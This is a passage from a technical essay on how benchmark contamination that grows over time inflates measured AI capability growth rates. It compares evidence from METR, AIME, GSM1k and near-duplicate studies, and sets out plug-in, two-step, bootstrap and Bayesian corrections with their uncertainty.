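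The 0.12 is therefore a shaky measure of accumulated inflation. Ho and colleagues published their code, so someone could regress each model's gap on its release date without collecting new scores. Until someone does, treating the 0.12 as accumulated inflation is a working assumption.

### METR's public and private tasks

METR's tasks allow a more direct comparison, because METR knows which of them it has published. Descriptions and solutions are public for 34 of the 228 tasks in the current suite. These include 28 of the 157 tasks from HCAST, a collection of software tasks, and all five from RE-Bench, a set of long AI research problems. The public listings include a request that developers not train on the tasks.

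When METR refitted its time horizons on the private tasks alone, most models' 50% horizons rose or fell by no more than 5–10%. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

In the running example, the logarithm of the horizon rises by 3.69 per capability unit, so a 10% fall in the horizon is 0.03 units and the fall for Claude Opus 4.6 is 0.14 units. The refit compares the whole suite with its private part, so these changes already reflect the weight of the public tasks. The following estimates assume that the horizon of the first GPT-4, released about three years earlier, did not change. If the entire fall for Claude Opus 4.6 were inflation, the drift between the two models would be about 0.05 units a year. If its horizon had fallen by only 10%, the drift would be about 0.01. A line fitted to many models would tilt by less than 0.05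 units a year, because only one model's horizon fell that much.

METR doubts that the fall reflects contamination. Almost all of it came from four RE-Bench tasks, on which Claude Opus 4.5 had succeeded in 0% to 50% of attempts and Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. All four are optimization tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6 is unusually good at those, including ones outside METR's suite. METR suspects that the result mostly shows how much a few tasks can move a horizon.

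That seems right to me as far as it goes, but the comparison couldn't have separated the two explanations anyway.

Removing the public tasks removes every RE-Bench task, so it changes the type of task as well as the exposure. A cleaner test would compare public and private tasks of the same type and length, but a suite of 228 tasks is unlikely to contain enough of these. Without the public tasks, the 80% horizons (the task lengths at which models succeed 80% of the time) changed more than the 50% horizons, and most recent models did somewhat worse. Either drift or a change in the mix of tasks would produce that pattern.

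Witkin's *Against the METR graph* puts the exposure much higher. Witkin checked 35 of the 46 HCAST task families in METR's original suite. Eleven had public solutions, and another ten had public tasks without solutions, so Witkin concluded that almost two thirds carried some risk of contamination. This differs from METR's count partly because Witkin counted families in an older suite and included tasks without published solutions. Witkin also argues that the inflation would be uneven across tasks. For a growth rate, the unevenness that matters is across model release dates, and METR's refit found little of it at the 50% level outside one model.

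### A test with a release date built in

AIME 2025 is a mathematics competition for American high-school students, and its questions became public in February 2025. Models released earlier cannot have trained on them. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used this to look for a jump in scores. They compared AIME 2025 with MATH-500, an older set of mathematics problems that predates every model in their sample, and fitted the regression

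logit(AIME score) = a + b × logit(MATH-500 score) + γ × (1 if released after 6 February 2025, otherwise 0)

A positive γ means that later models do better on AIME 2025 than their MATH-500 scores predict. The estimate from 90 models was positive but not statistically significant (p = 0.15). The paper concludes that there is no clear evidence of contamination but that a modest amount remains possible.

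This design comes closer to measuring drift than a single gap does, because it compares earlier models with later ones. Dividing γ by the benchmark's slope converts it into capability units, and dividing again by the average time between the two groups gives a yearly rate for that benchmark. This calculation requires the value of γ itself, but the p-value gives only the ratio of γ to its standard error, about 1.4 if the test was two-sided.

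The estimate of γ could be wrong in either direction. If later models' MATH-500 scores are also more inflated, their predicted AIME scores will be too high and γ will be too low. But many of the later models are reasoning models, which may have improved more on hard competition questions than on the easier problems in MATH-500. That would make γ positive even without contamination.

### Why an insignificant gap is not zero

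Neither test reached significance, but the test of reported benchmarks had too little power to justify setting κ to zero. With a standard error of 0.10, it would detect a real gap of 0.12 at the 5% level only about a quarter of the time. For an 80% chance of detection, the gap would have to be about 0.27 units, or half a year of progress.

Both estimates are also positive. If the two tests were independent and two-sided, combining them would give a p-value of about 0.06. The tests probably share many models, so the evidence is weaker than that, but it still points towards some inflation.

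Tools that look for contamination in a model's behaviour have the same weakness. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested several and got the correct answer in only 201 of 335 evaluations. One method raised false alarms when the suspect questions and the clean ones differed in style or content. Another had too little data, because benchmarks are tiny compared with training corpora. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) recommends distinguishing results that may be wrong because the comparison set is unsuitable from those that may be uninformative because the sample is small. With so little data, a negative result is weak evidence about κ, and the standard error is more useful than the detector's yes-or-no answer.

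### Newly written and altered questions

Another approach is to write new questions that resemble an old benchmark. The best-known early example is GSM1k, a set of 1,205 problems that Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned for *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* to match GSM8k, a set of arithmetic word problems. Some models scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k, but frontier models showed little or no drop. People solved slightly more of the new problems than of the old in the same time, so GSM1k may be a little easier, which would hide some of the inflation in GSM8k scores.

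Frontier models may have seen GSM8k despite the frontier result. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without signs of overfitting, and its developer is unlikely to have filtered the data for that model alone. The paper favors the explanation that a strong enough model can solve such problems whether or not it has seen them, in which case leakage adds nothing to the score. On an easy benchmark, inflation can therefore shrink as models improve, which pushes κ down.

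Harder tests from 2026 show larger gaps. MaxxBench changes the requirements or the starting code of 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a coding benchmark. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a replication in which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 75.8% on the original tasks and 62.5% on the altered ones, while Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 83.8% and 68.0%.

The two drops must be converted from percentage points to capability units before they can be used to estimate κ. They are 0.63 and 0.89 on the logit scale, and dividing by a benchmark slope of 2 gives 0.32 and 0.44 capability units. If this benchmark is one of ten equally weighted benchmarks and the other nine are uncontaminated, the overall scores are too high by 0.03 and 0.04. These figures assume that the altered tasks are no harder than the originals, but rewritten tests often differ in difficulty.

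Comparing two gaps removes that problem if the alteration adds the same difficulty to both. *AlgoBench* (2026) compares results on programming problems with results on altered versions, grouped by the year the original appeared. The gap was 38.2 percentage points for problems from 2020 and 23.1 for those from 2024. Assuming equal added difficulty, the difference of 15.1 points, or nearly 4 points for each year of age, reflects the older problems' longer exposure. A benchmark's inflation could grow at a similar pace while it stays in use, although models may respond differently to questions from different years for other reasons.

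### Near-duplicates in training data

Developers try to remove test questions from their training data, usually by searching for matching strings of text, but this misses reworded questions. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for these near-duplicates in the public training data of the model Olmo 3. They checked all of the data from the later training stages and 1% of the much larger collection from the first stage, using a similarity search followed by an AI judge.

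They found at least one near-duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems in their CodeForces set of competitive programming tasks. Together, the standard filters they tried would have removed 11% of the CodeForces near-duplicates and under 1% of the MBPP ones.

The team then measured how near-duplicates affect scores. They estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP problem, and applied that rate to MuSR, a reasoning benchmark that had no near-duplicates in Olmo 3's later training data. They trained three small models on 10,000 examples each, with and without reworded versions of half of MuSR's questions. The contaminated models scored 10 to 11 percentage points higher than the clean ones on the other half, which they had not seen in any form. For Olmo 3, part of the difference came from the clean model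 getting worse during training.

These experiments show that ordinary amounts of near-duplication can inflate scores, at least in small models, but they do not measure how the inflation changes over time. Spiesberger and colleagues suspect that the problem has grown along with training corpora, and there is some evidence on how exposure has changed. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) found no questions from AIME 2024 or GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, in two older text collections, but found 10% of the AIME questions and 0.9% of the GPQA questions in a web crawl from January 2025. A rise from zero is expected for new benchmarks, because text collected before their release can hardly contain their questions. For most older benchmarks, the 2025 crawl had less contamination than the larger 2022 collection, so newer data does not always bring more exposure.

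The clearest dated comparison is between two successive models from one developer. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* counts the tasks on which a model, while working on a solution, stated rules that appear only in the hidden tests of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Kimi K3 did this on 1 of 63 tasks and Kimi K3.1 Pro on 9 of 63. Exposure grew between the releases, but the counts do not measure how many points the models gained from it.

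Contamination also varies widely between developers. The same paper tested four base models, which are models before the final stages of training, and rescored them with every question they could recite marked wrong. The average over 20 benchmarks fell by 1.3 points for one model and by 16.6 for another. The models might have answered some of those questions correctly anyway, so the drops can overstate the effect of the detected leakage. With differences this large, the average inflation at the frontier can change just because a different developer takes the lead.

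### When the comparison set is contaminated too

All the gaps above understate inflation if scores on the comparison questions are inflated as well. The MuSR experiment rules out using unseen questions from the same benchmark as the comparison. Scores on related benchmarks can be inflated too. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on near-duplicates of MBPP, its score on HumanEval, another coding benchmark, rose from 55% to 67%. *Gaperon* (2025), which describes a model deliberately trained on test questions, reports gains of up to 17 points on benchmarks left out of the contaminated data.

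Keeping test questions private or using new ones only partly protects against contamination. *How to game the METR plot* points out that even METR's private tasks have public topics. Recently published questions can repeat older material, and *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) cautions that a recent date alone does not make a test set clean.

If inflation is also growing on the comparison set, an analyst who treats that set as clean will underestimate κ. In the list that Ho and colleagues published, 26 of 41 benchmarks count as reported, so take w = 0.63 as a rough weight. Suppose inflation grows by 0.10 units a year on reported benchmarks and by 0.04 on the rest, so the gap grows by 0.06 a year. The analyst calculates κ = 0.63 × 0.06 = 0.04, but the true value is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. If inflation grew equally fast on both sets, the gap would not grow, however large κ was.

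### Values for the running example

The running example starts from the gap of 0.12 that Ho and colleagues found, because it is already in capability units and comes from the same data as the growth rate. Turning this gap into inputs requires the following assumptions.

| Input | Value (units a year) | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Central value of κ | 0.06 | The gap is inflation, grew from zero over two years, and applies in full to the overall score |
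| Standard error of κ | 0.05 | The average p-value of 0.22 is two-sided |
| Alternative standard error | 0.08 | The average p-value of 0.22 is one-sided |
| Range for bounds | 0 to 0.12 | Inflation has not fallen, and the gap took at least a year to build up |

Assuming a starting gap of zero is reasonable for leaked questions, because the test uses benchmarks from 2024 or later and no model could have trained on them before they existed. The assumption is less reasonable for tuning to a type of task, which can begin before a particular benchmark appears. The data end in late 2025, so the longest period available is roughly two years.

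Applying the gap in full would be exactly right if the overall score came only from reported benchmarks and the comparison set were clean. With a weight of 0.63, κ is still 0.06 if inflation on the comparison set grows by about 0.02 a year. The central value therefore allows for a little contamination in the comparison set, but the data don't determine how much.

The upper bound of 0.12 has a second justification. The measured gap is an average over models. If the gap grew steadily from zero over two years and developers released models at an even pace, the newest models would have a gap of 0.24 units, twice the average, and the drift would be 0.12 units a year.

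The range and the standard error reflect different sources of uncertainty. With a standard error of 0.05, a 95% interval for κ runs from −0.04 to 0.16, which extends beyond both ends of the range. The range excludes negative drift by assumption and does not account for sampling error in the gap. The standard error is calculated as if the two-year period were known. If the gap had built up over one year, κ would be 0.12 with a standard error of 0.10, and over three years it would be 0.04 with a standard error of 0.03.

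A forecaster using 2026 data has reason to consider higher values. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls that benchmark, one of the nine in the reported set, "increasingly contaminated", and the Kimi results suggest that exposure to some tests has risen since. Neither source gives a rate in capability units, so the example still uses 0.06.

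## Subtracting a point estimate and why the interval stays too narrow

The quickest way to use an estimate of contamination drift is to subtract it. A *plug-in correction* puts a single best estimate into a formula as if it were the known true value. For a growth rate, the analyst does the following:

1. Estimate the inflation, for example from the gap between exposed and comparison benchmarks.
2. Subtract it from the benchmark scores, from the capability scores or directly from the slope.
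3. Refit the line if the scores have changed.
4. Report the new slope with the usual regression interval.

In the running example, the measured rate is 0.55 units a year, with a standard error of 0.056. The central value of κ, based on the gap between reported and unreported benchmarks, is 0.06. Subtracting it gives a corrected rate of 0.49, with an interval of 0.38 to 0.60. The doubling time becomes 4.6 months, with an interval of 3.8 to 5.9.

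Subtracting 0.06 moves the growth interval down but leaves it 0.22 wide. The doubling-time interval widens from 1.7 months to 2.1, but only because doubling time is inversely proportional to the growth rate. Neither interval accounts for uncertainty in the 0.06 estimate.

Refitting the line to the corrected scores doesn't widen the interval, because lowering each capability score by 0.06 for every year since the start of the data changes only the line's slope.

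Correcting each model separately works a little better, because independent errors in the corrections scatter the models around the line and widen the regression interval accordingly. But much of the error in κ is shared across models. If the true gap is 0.20 rather than 0.12, every correction built on it is too small in the same proportion, and this error can't be detected from the scatter.

### The missing variance

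Write r̂ for the measured rate and κ̂ for the estimated drift. The variance of an estimate, Var, is the square of its standard error. For the difference between two estimates,

Var(r̂ − κ̂) = Var(r̂) + Var(κ̂) − 2Cov(r̂, κ̂)

The covariance in the last term is positive if the two estimates tend to err in the same direction. If they come from independent data, the covariance is zero and the variances add. The plug-in correction leaves out Var(κ̂).

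With a standard error of 0.05 for κ̂, the corrected rate has a standard error of √(0.056² + 0.05²) = 0.075. The interval becomes 0.34 to 0.64, 34% wider than the plug-in interval, and the doubling time ranges from 3.5 to 6.6 months. With the alternative standard error of 0.08 for κ̂, the interval is 0.30 to 0.68.

*CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026), a method for auditing benchmarks for contamination, adds variances in the same way. It compares a model's advantage on published questions with its advantage on private control questions. When the two samples are independent, the combined interval is about 38% narrower than one built from the ends of two separate intervals. *CleanScore* uses the combined interval only when both samples are large enough for a normal approximation.

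### When the same models supply both estimates

In the running example, the estimates of the growth rate and the gap are probably not independent, because they come from the same data. If some recent models had lucky runs on the reported benchmarks, that luck raises both the measured growth rate and the apparent drift, so subtracting the drift from the rate removes part of the error. Lucky runs on the unreported benchmarks raise the measured rate but lower the apparent drift, so subtracting adds to the error.

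One case has an exact answer. Let the analyst estimate a growth rate E from the exposed benchmarks and another, N, from the comparison benchmarks. If the exposed benchmarks have weight w, the overall rate is wE + (1 − w)N. If the comparison set is clean, the estimated drift is w(E − N). Subtracting gives

wE + (1 − w)N − w(E − N) = N

The corrected rate equals the growth rate on the comparison benchmarks. Subtracting the drift therefore gives the same result as discarding the exposed benchmarks, and the correct interval is the one computed from the comparison benchmarks alone.

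If w = 0.63 as before, E and N are equally precise, and the standard errors are still 0.056 and 0.05, the correlation between r̂ and κ̂ is about 0.18. Accounting for this correlation lowers the standard error of the corrected rate from 0.075 to 0.068. The plug-in interval would be wide enough only if the correlation reached 0.45. A correlation of −0.5 would raise the standard error to 0.092. An analyst with the raw scores should calculate the covariance, and one without them can assume independence and say so.

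### Two-step standard errors

Economists face the same problem when they estimate a quantity they can't observe, such as people's expectations, and use the estimates as an input to a second regression. Murphy and Topel (1985), in *Estimation and Inference in Two-Step Econometric Models*, pointed out that the second regression's standard errors don't account for the sampling error in that input, so the resulting tests are biased even in large samples.

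Hardin (2002), in *The robust variance estimator for two-stage models*, gives their corrected variance in matrix form:

V₂ + V₂(CV₁Cᵀ − RV₁Cᵀ − CV₁Rᵀ)V₂

V₁ is the variance of the first-step estimate, and V₂ is the variance of the second-step estimate, computed as if the first were exact. C measures how strongly the second step depends on the first, and R measures how much noise the two steps share. The raised T marks a transposed matrix. In the running example, these are all single numbers. V₁ is 0.05² and V₂ is 0.056², and V₂C equals 1 because raising κ̂ by 0.01 lowers the corrected rate by 0.01. The formula then reduces to V₂ + V₁ − 2V₂RV₁, which is again the variance of a difference, with V₂RV₁ as the covariance.

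Hardin's worked example shows how large the correction can be. The first step uses data on 100 credit card applicants to predict the probability that an application succeeds. The second uses that prediction, along with age, income and spending, to explain how many derogatory reports an applicant has. The corrected standard errors are roughly double the naive ones. This weakens the apparently strong evidence for an effect of spending, whose coefficient is 3.4 standard errors from zero before the Murphy–Topel correction and 1.6 after it. A second method, which relies less on the statistical model being right, gives 2.3. In Hardin's simulations with a correctly specified model, the Murphy–Topel 95% intervals contained the true value 94% to 98% of the time.

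More data can make the plug-in interval less likely to contain the true rate. Suppose ten times as many models reduced the slope's standard error to 0.018 without improving the estimate of κ. The plug-in interval would shrink to 0.035 on either side of the estimate, although a margin of about 0.10 is needed to cover the error in κ̂ alone. The interval would then contain the true rate only about half the time.

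Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found the same limit in a related problem in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. Evaluators often use one AI model to grade another's answers, then correct the score for the grader's error rates, estimated from a sample that humans also graded. With unlimited test questions, the width of the correct interval depends only on the size of the human-graded sample.

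### Bootstrapping the whole calculation

The matrix formula requires derivatives of both steps. A bootstrap avoids them, provided that the correction is inside the loop:

1. Draw models at random with replacement, keeping each model's scores together. Draw benchmarks too, separately within the reported and unreported sets.
2. Re-estimate the gap from this draw and convert it into κ̂.
3. Refit the growth line to the same draw and subtract this round's κ̂.
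4. Record the result, repeat a few thousand times and take the middle 95%.

Each round uses one draw for both estimates, so the spread of the results includes their covariance. The standard error of the gap came from a test that shuffled benchmarks between the two sets, so resampling only models would miss the part of the error that comes from benchmarks.

If the correction comes from separate data, the analyst should resample those data separately. Fiedler (2026) does this for AI graders in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, resampling the human-graded answers independently of the test questions. When comparing two models, Fiedler also keeps both models' answers to each question together.

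Forecasters often have only a published κ̂ and its standard error. They then need only draw κ from a normal distribution with mean 0.06 and standard deviation 0.05, draw the measured rate from one with mean 0.55 and standard deviation 0.056, and subtract κ from it. Repeating this many times gives the same interval as before, 0.34 to 0.64. *Treatment effects beyond the mean using GAMLSS* (2018) describes a nested version for more complicated models, which repeats the second step many times for each first-step draw, so 100 first-step draws with 50 repeats each would give 5,000 results.

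The easiest mistake is to calculate κ̂ once, before the loop starts. The bootstrap then gives the plug-in interval of 0.38 to 0.60 however many rounds it runs. Even a correct bootstrap holds the assumptions fixed, including that the gap took two years to build up, so it accounts only for the sampling error in κ̂.

### When the plug-in is good enough

A plug-in correction is adequate when the error it leaves out is much smaller than the error it includes. If k is the standard error of κ̂ divided by the standard error of the slope, and the two estimates are independent, the correct interval is √(1 + k²) times as wide as the plug-in interval.

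| k | Extra width needed | How often a plug-in 95% interval contains the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 5% | 94% |
| 0.50 | 12% | 92% |
| 0.89 (running example) | 34% | 86% |
| 1.43 (running example, alternative standard error) | 74% | 74% |

The last column assumes that κ̂ is unbiased. A reasonable rule of thumb is to accept the plug-in interval when k is a third or less, since few readers would act differently on an interval that is 5% wider. To meet that threshold, the running example would need a standard error of about 0.019 for κ̂, which would take roughly seven times as much independent evidence on the gap.

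The error from the first step of a two-step analysis is sometimes negligible. *Licensing and Innovation Regimes in Pharmaceutical R&D* (2026) uses estimated probabilities that drug projects succeed as an input to a second model. Its two-step bootstrap, with 500 rounds, shows that the first step adds almost nothing to the final standard errors. This check is easy enough to run routinely, and *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), a study of quality-adjusted AI prices, also carries the error in its capability estimates into its index.

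A noisy correction can also be worse than none. The expected squared error of the uncorrected rate is Var(r̂) + κ², because the whole drift remains as bias. With an unbiased, independent correction, it is Var(r̂) + Var(κ̂). Subtracting κ̂ therefore reduces the expected squared error only if the true drift is larger than the standard error of κ̂. In the running example, that standard error is 0.05, barely below the central drift estimate of 0.06, and the alternative standard error is 0.08. Even so, the original interval of 0.44 to 0.66 is not justified, because it treats κ as exactly zero.

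*Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that shows the same trade-off. It used pairs of models that differed only in whether their training data included test questions, so the clean model's score showed what the contaminated one should have got. Each simulated test had 500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, with 30% of the questions leaked. When each leaked question had appeared once in training, the uncorrected score was typically off by 1.8 percentage points, and the four corrections were off by 1.7 to 7.4. When the leaked questions had appeared 64 or 256 times, the uncorrected error was 13.1 points, and the best correction reduced it to 1.8.

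### Corrections with their own bias

Everything so far assumes that κ̂ is right on average. If it is not, adding its variance widens the interval around the wrong center.

Wei and colleagues found a clear case of this. One of their corrections gives less weight to questions the model has probably memorized, and it works when leaks are random. But when the hard questions leaked, the remaining questions were easier than the full test, and the corrected score was still off by 22.3 points, compared with 29.2 for the uncorrected score.

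Rewording has a different weakness because leaking a question can also raise accuracy on paraphrases of it. When Opoku and Banahene trained four models on published arithmetic questions, accuracy rose by 25 points on the original wording and by 19 points on paraphrases the models had never seen. An audit that compares the two would find an advantage of only about 6 points. Opoku and Banahene estimate that such an audit misses 76% of the effect, with a 95% interval of 50% to 113%. If that share were the same for other models, an estimate of κ built from paraphrase gaps would be about four times too small.

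A correction can also fail because the analyst estimated it on unsuitable data. Suppose an AI grader accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. A model with true accuracy θ then scores 0.3 + 0.6θ, so the correction is to subtract 0.3 and divide by 0.6. But on questions that are easier to grade, the grader may make fewer mistakes, and a model might score 0.95, which the formula turns into an accuracy of 108%. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), 30 of 35 corrected scores were above 100%, and for 28 of those the entire confidence interval was too. The error rates came from a full set of questions that was harder than the subsets being corrected.

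Analysts can spot impossible values, but errors in comparisons between models can be harder to see. Fiedler found such an error with biology questions from a harder version of MMLU, where the grader was much more reliable on one model's answers than on the other's. Applying the same error rates to both models gave a difference in accuracy that was negative with high confidence, when the true difference was positive. A growth rate is also a comparison between models, so a correction estimated mainly on recent models may not suit older ones.

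### The ImageNet replication

The best-documented case of a misleading gap comes from image recognition. For most of a decade, researchers had tuned models against the same test images from ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs. This is milder than training on the answers, but it could inflate scores in the same way. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated the original collection process to build a new test set of 10,000 images. Every model scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on it, a drop they equated to about five years of progress.

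Recht and colleagues argued against subtracting those lost points as inflation. If later models had been tuned more closely to the old images, they should have lost more accuracy on the new ones. Instead, each point gained on the old test corresponded to 1.11 points on the new one, with a 95% interval of 1.07 to 1.19. The researchers suspected that the new images were slightly harder. When they changed only the rule for choosing images from the same pool, average accuracy moved by 14 points.

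They had tried to match the difficulty of the two sets. For each image, they asked at least ten people whether it showed the object in its label, and called the share who said yes its *selection frequency*. They then chose new images with the same spread of selection frequencies as the old ones. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues realized in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) that this matching was biased, because so few people give only a noisy measurement of an image's selection frequency.

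They explain the bias with coins. Pile A contains coins that always land heads, and pile B contains fair coins. To find matches for pile A, someone flips each coin in pile B ten times and keeps those that land heads every time. A few fair coins pass by luck, and their ten flips look the same as a rigged coin's. Likewise, the new images came from a pool with many poor candidates, so some of those chosen had been lucky with their ten judges.

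Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 new people about each image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones, whereas the original measurements had been slightly higher for the new images. Reweighting the new images by the fresh measurements cut the average accuracy gap from 11.7 points to 5.7. Some of the same bias remained because 40 people is still a finite sample. The jackknife, a standard bias correction, reduced the gap to 4.6 points, and a statistical model of the noise reduced it to 3.6.

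| | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy gap, in points | 11.7 ± 1.0 | 3.6 ± 1.5 |
| Points gained on the new test per point on the old | 1.13 ± 0.05 | 1.01 ± 0.09 |

Both corrected figures have wider intervals than the originals, as they should when the correction is itself an estimate. The original interval for the gap was narrow and far from the corrected value. Someone who had subtracted the original 11.7 points as inflation would have removed more than three times the corrected gap of 3.6 points, and even those 3.6 points may not be inflation. Engstrom and colleagues suggest that differences between the judges, which they did not model, could explain more of the gap.

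The second row matters more for a growth rate. A slope of 1.13 suggests that progress on the old test understated progress on new images, which in this example would mean a negative drift. The corrected slope is compatible with drift in either direction, so the flaw in the comparison set affected the trend as well as the level.

### METR's correction for noisy task lengths

METR's adjustment for errors in its human task times is an example of a correction that includes its own uncertainty, though it doesn't address contamination. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts take within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and that 80% of its researchers' guesses are within a factor of 4. The largest values in any noisy list tend to be overestimates, so the longest tasks are probably shorter than estimated, and this error inflates the 50% time horizons of the strongest models.

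Nobody can remove the noise, but METR can add more and see what happens. The technique is called *simulation-extrapolation*, or SIMEX:

1. Estimate how much noise the task lengths already contain.
2. Add a further dose, λ times the existing noise variance, and refit the time horizon. Do this with 200 simulated datasets at each of several values of λ.
3. Fit the curve horizon(λ) = horizon(0) × e^(βλ), where β measures how fast added noise lengthens the horizon.
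4. Extend the curve back to λ = −1, where the noise would be zero. The corrected horizon is the observed one times e^(−β).

For Claude Opus 4.6, the corrected horizon is 7 hours 38 minutes, 36% below the uncorrected value. With other success curves that METR could fit reliably, the corrected horizon ranged from 6 hours 49 minutes to 7 hours 51 minutes. This agreement suggests that the result depends little on the choice of curve, but it doesn't show that the extrapolation is accurate, because there are no data in that region.

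The simulations also show why METR's overall estimate for frontier models, a reduction of about 30%, has a range of 0% to 60%. Adding about as much noise as the data already contain increased the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 0% to 150%. No increase requires no correction, and undoing a 150% increase means dividing the horizon by 2.5, which is a 60% reduction.

A forecaster who simply plugged in the 30% would ignore the uncertainty in that estimate. METR found that the noise had little effect on the 50% horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5, so the correction lowers the recent end of the trend and lengthens the doubling time. Lowering only Claude Opus 4.5's horizon by 30% increases METR's doubling time from 131 days to about 142. Reductions from 0% to 60% give doubling times from 131 to 164 days, which exceeds the published upper bound of 161 days even before adding sampling error.

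METR calculated only point estimates of the corrected horizons for individual models because the simulations take a lot of computation. Copying the figure of 7 hours 38 minutes without the range of 0% to 60% is therefore a plug-in correction.

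## Fitting growth and inflation together in a Bayesian model

A plug-in correction estimates the drift and then subtracts it. A joint Bayesian model treats the drift as another unknown with its own probability distribution, so the growth rate estimate includes uncertainty about the drift without a separate formula. Greenland (2005), in *Multiple-bias modelling for analysis of observational data*, argued for this kind of model because conventional results reflect only random error. Readers must then judge possible biases informally, and they often judge them badly when the standard errors are small.

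The analyst has to supply a prior for each bias. The prior for contamination drift matters more than anything else in the model, because the benchmark scores barely change it.

### The model, line by line

The fit in Epoch AI's *Methodology* is a good starting point, but it lacks an inflation term and a trend. Adding both gives a model with five lines, where the subscript m stands for an AI model and b for a benchmark.

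1. score ~ Beta, with mean μ and standard deviation 2σ_b√(μ(1 − μ))
2. logit(μ) = α_b(C_m − D_b) + δ_mb
3. δ_mb = α_b κ_b t_m
4. κ_b = κ + d_b, where d_b ~ Normal(0, s²) and the d_b average to zero
5. C_m = a + r t_m + e_m, where e_m ~ Normal(0, ω²)

The first two lines are Epoch AI's equation plus the inflation term δ. In the third line, t_m is the model's release date in years since the start of the data, and κ_b is the drift on benchmark b. κ_b is multiplied by the slope α_b, so it is in capability units per year. If κ_b is 0.06 and the slope is 2, a model released two years after the start has a δ of 2 × 0.06 × 2 = 0.24, which raises a score of 50% to 56%. Constant inflation needs no separate term because the benchmark's difficulty absorbs it.

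The fourth line is the hierarchical prior. Each benchmark b has its own drift κ_b, scattered around the overall drift κ with a spread s estimated from the data. A benchmark with few scores gets a drift close to κ, while one with many scores can differ more. The average of the κ_b uses the same α² weights as the bias formula for capability scores.

The fifth line is the growth trend, and r is the true growth rate. Each posterior draw contains a value of r, so the middle 95% of those values is the credible interval. Converting every draw with 2.254/r and taking the middle 95% again gives the interval for the doubling time.

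Some practical choices remain before this will run:

- **Units.** Epoch AI fixes its raw scale by making the difficulties sum to zero and the slopes have a geometric mean of one. The drift values in the running example are in the units of Ho and colleagues, so an analyst who wants to use them should instead give WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.
- **Noise.** The beta distribution works for Epoch AI with priors on the noise of each benchmark. *The Price of Intelligence*, which fits a similar scale to 4,605 Epoch scores without such priors, found that the beta likelihood had no maximum on its data. It used normal errors on the logits instead, with one standard deviation for all benchmarks.
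- **Frontier.** To estimate growth at the frontier, apply line 5 only to frontier models and give the others flat priors. The others still help to estimate the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes.

Line 5 also changes the capability estimates. Epoch AI makes no assumption about how capability relates to release date, but line 5 does, and it pulls the estimate for a model with few scores toward the trend line. In *The Price of Intelligence*, the standard error of a model's capability has a median of 0.135 but ranges from 0.03 to 3.3, so for some models the trend line would supply nearly all the information.

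### Why more data do not reveal the shared drift

Substituting lines 3, 4 and 5 into line 2 gives

logit(μ) = α_b[a + (r + κ)t_m + e_m + d_b t_m − D_b]

The growth rate and the shared drift appear only as the sum r + κ. A rate of 0.55 with no drift, 0.49 with a drift of 0.06, and 0.35 with a drift of 0.20 all predict the same scores. We can estimate the sum, which is the measured growth rate, from the data. We can also estimate each d_b, because the scores on a benchmark that drifts faster than the others diverge from theirs. A test that compares one benchmark with another, like the AIME test by Zhang and colleagues, provides evidence about these differences but not about the shared drift.

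*Relaxation Penalties and Priors for Plausible Modeling of Nonidentified Bias Sources* (Greenland, 2010) gives a survey example with the same structure. Researchers want to know what share of people had some exposure, but they have only self-reports. The true share equals the reported share minus a discrepancy. A larger survey gives a more precise estimate of the reported share but no information about the discrepancy, so it does not constrain the true share. Assuming that the discrepancy is zero amounts to using a prior with infinite information, which hardly anyone who knows the subject would hold.

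Gustafson (2011), in *On the Behaviour of Bayesian Credible Intervals in Partially Identified Models*, works out what happens to the posterior as such data accumulate. He rewrites the parameters so that the data depend on only one group of them. Here that group contains the measured rate g = r + κ, but not κ itself. With unlimited data, the posterior for g shrinks to a point, but the posterior for κ converges to its prior distribution given g. If the prior for κ does not depend on g, this limit is the original prior for κ.

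Rewriting the parameters also makes the model easier to sample. Even without an inflation term, the capabilities, difficulties and slopes in Epoch AI's model are so strongly correlated that the default sampler needs about 12,000 draws per chain. Adding r and κ as separate parameters creates a long ridge of equally good fits, which is even harder to sample. It is easier to sample g, draw κ from its prior and calculate r = g − κ.

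### The running example in closed form

With a normal prior for κ and a flat prior for g, the model doesn't need a sampler. The growth rate r is the difference between two independent normal variables, so its posterior matches the plug-in correction with the variance of κ̂ added. The posterior has a mean of 0.49 and a standard deviation of 0.075, which gives a 95% credible interval of 0.34 to 0.64 and a doubling time of 4.6 months (3.5 to 6.6). If the standard deviation of κ is 0.08, the interval for r is 0.30 to 0.68, about 1.7 times as wide as the original 0.44 to 0.66. The doubling time then ranges from 3.3 to 7.5 months.

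A joint model with a flat prior on growth adds no information about κ, so it can hardly give a different answer. Its advantage is handling benchmark-specific drift, missing scores and non-normal priors in one calculation.

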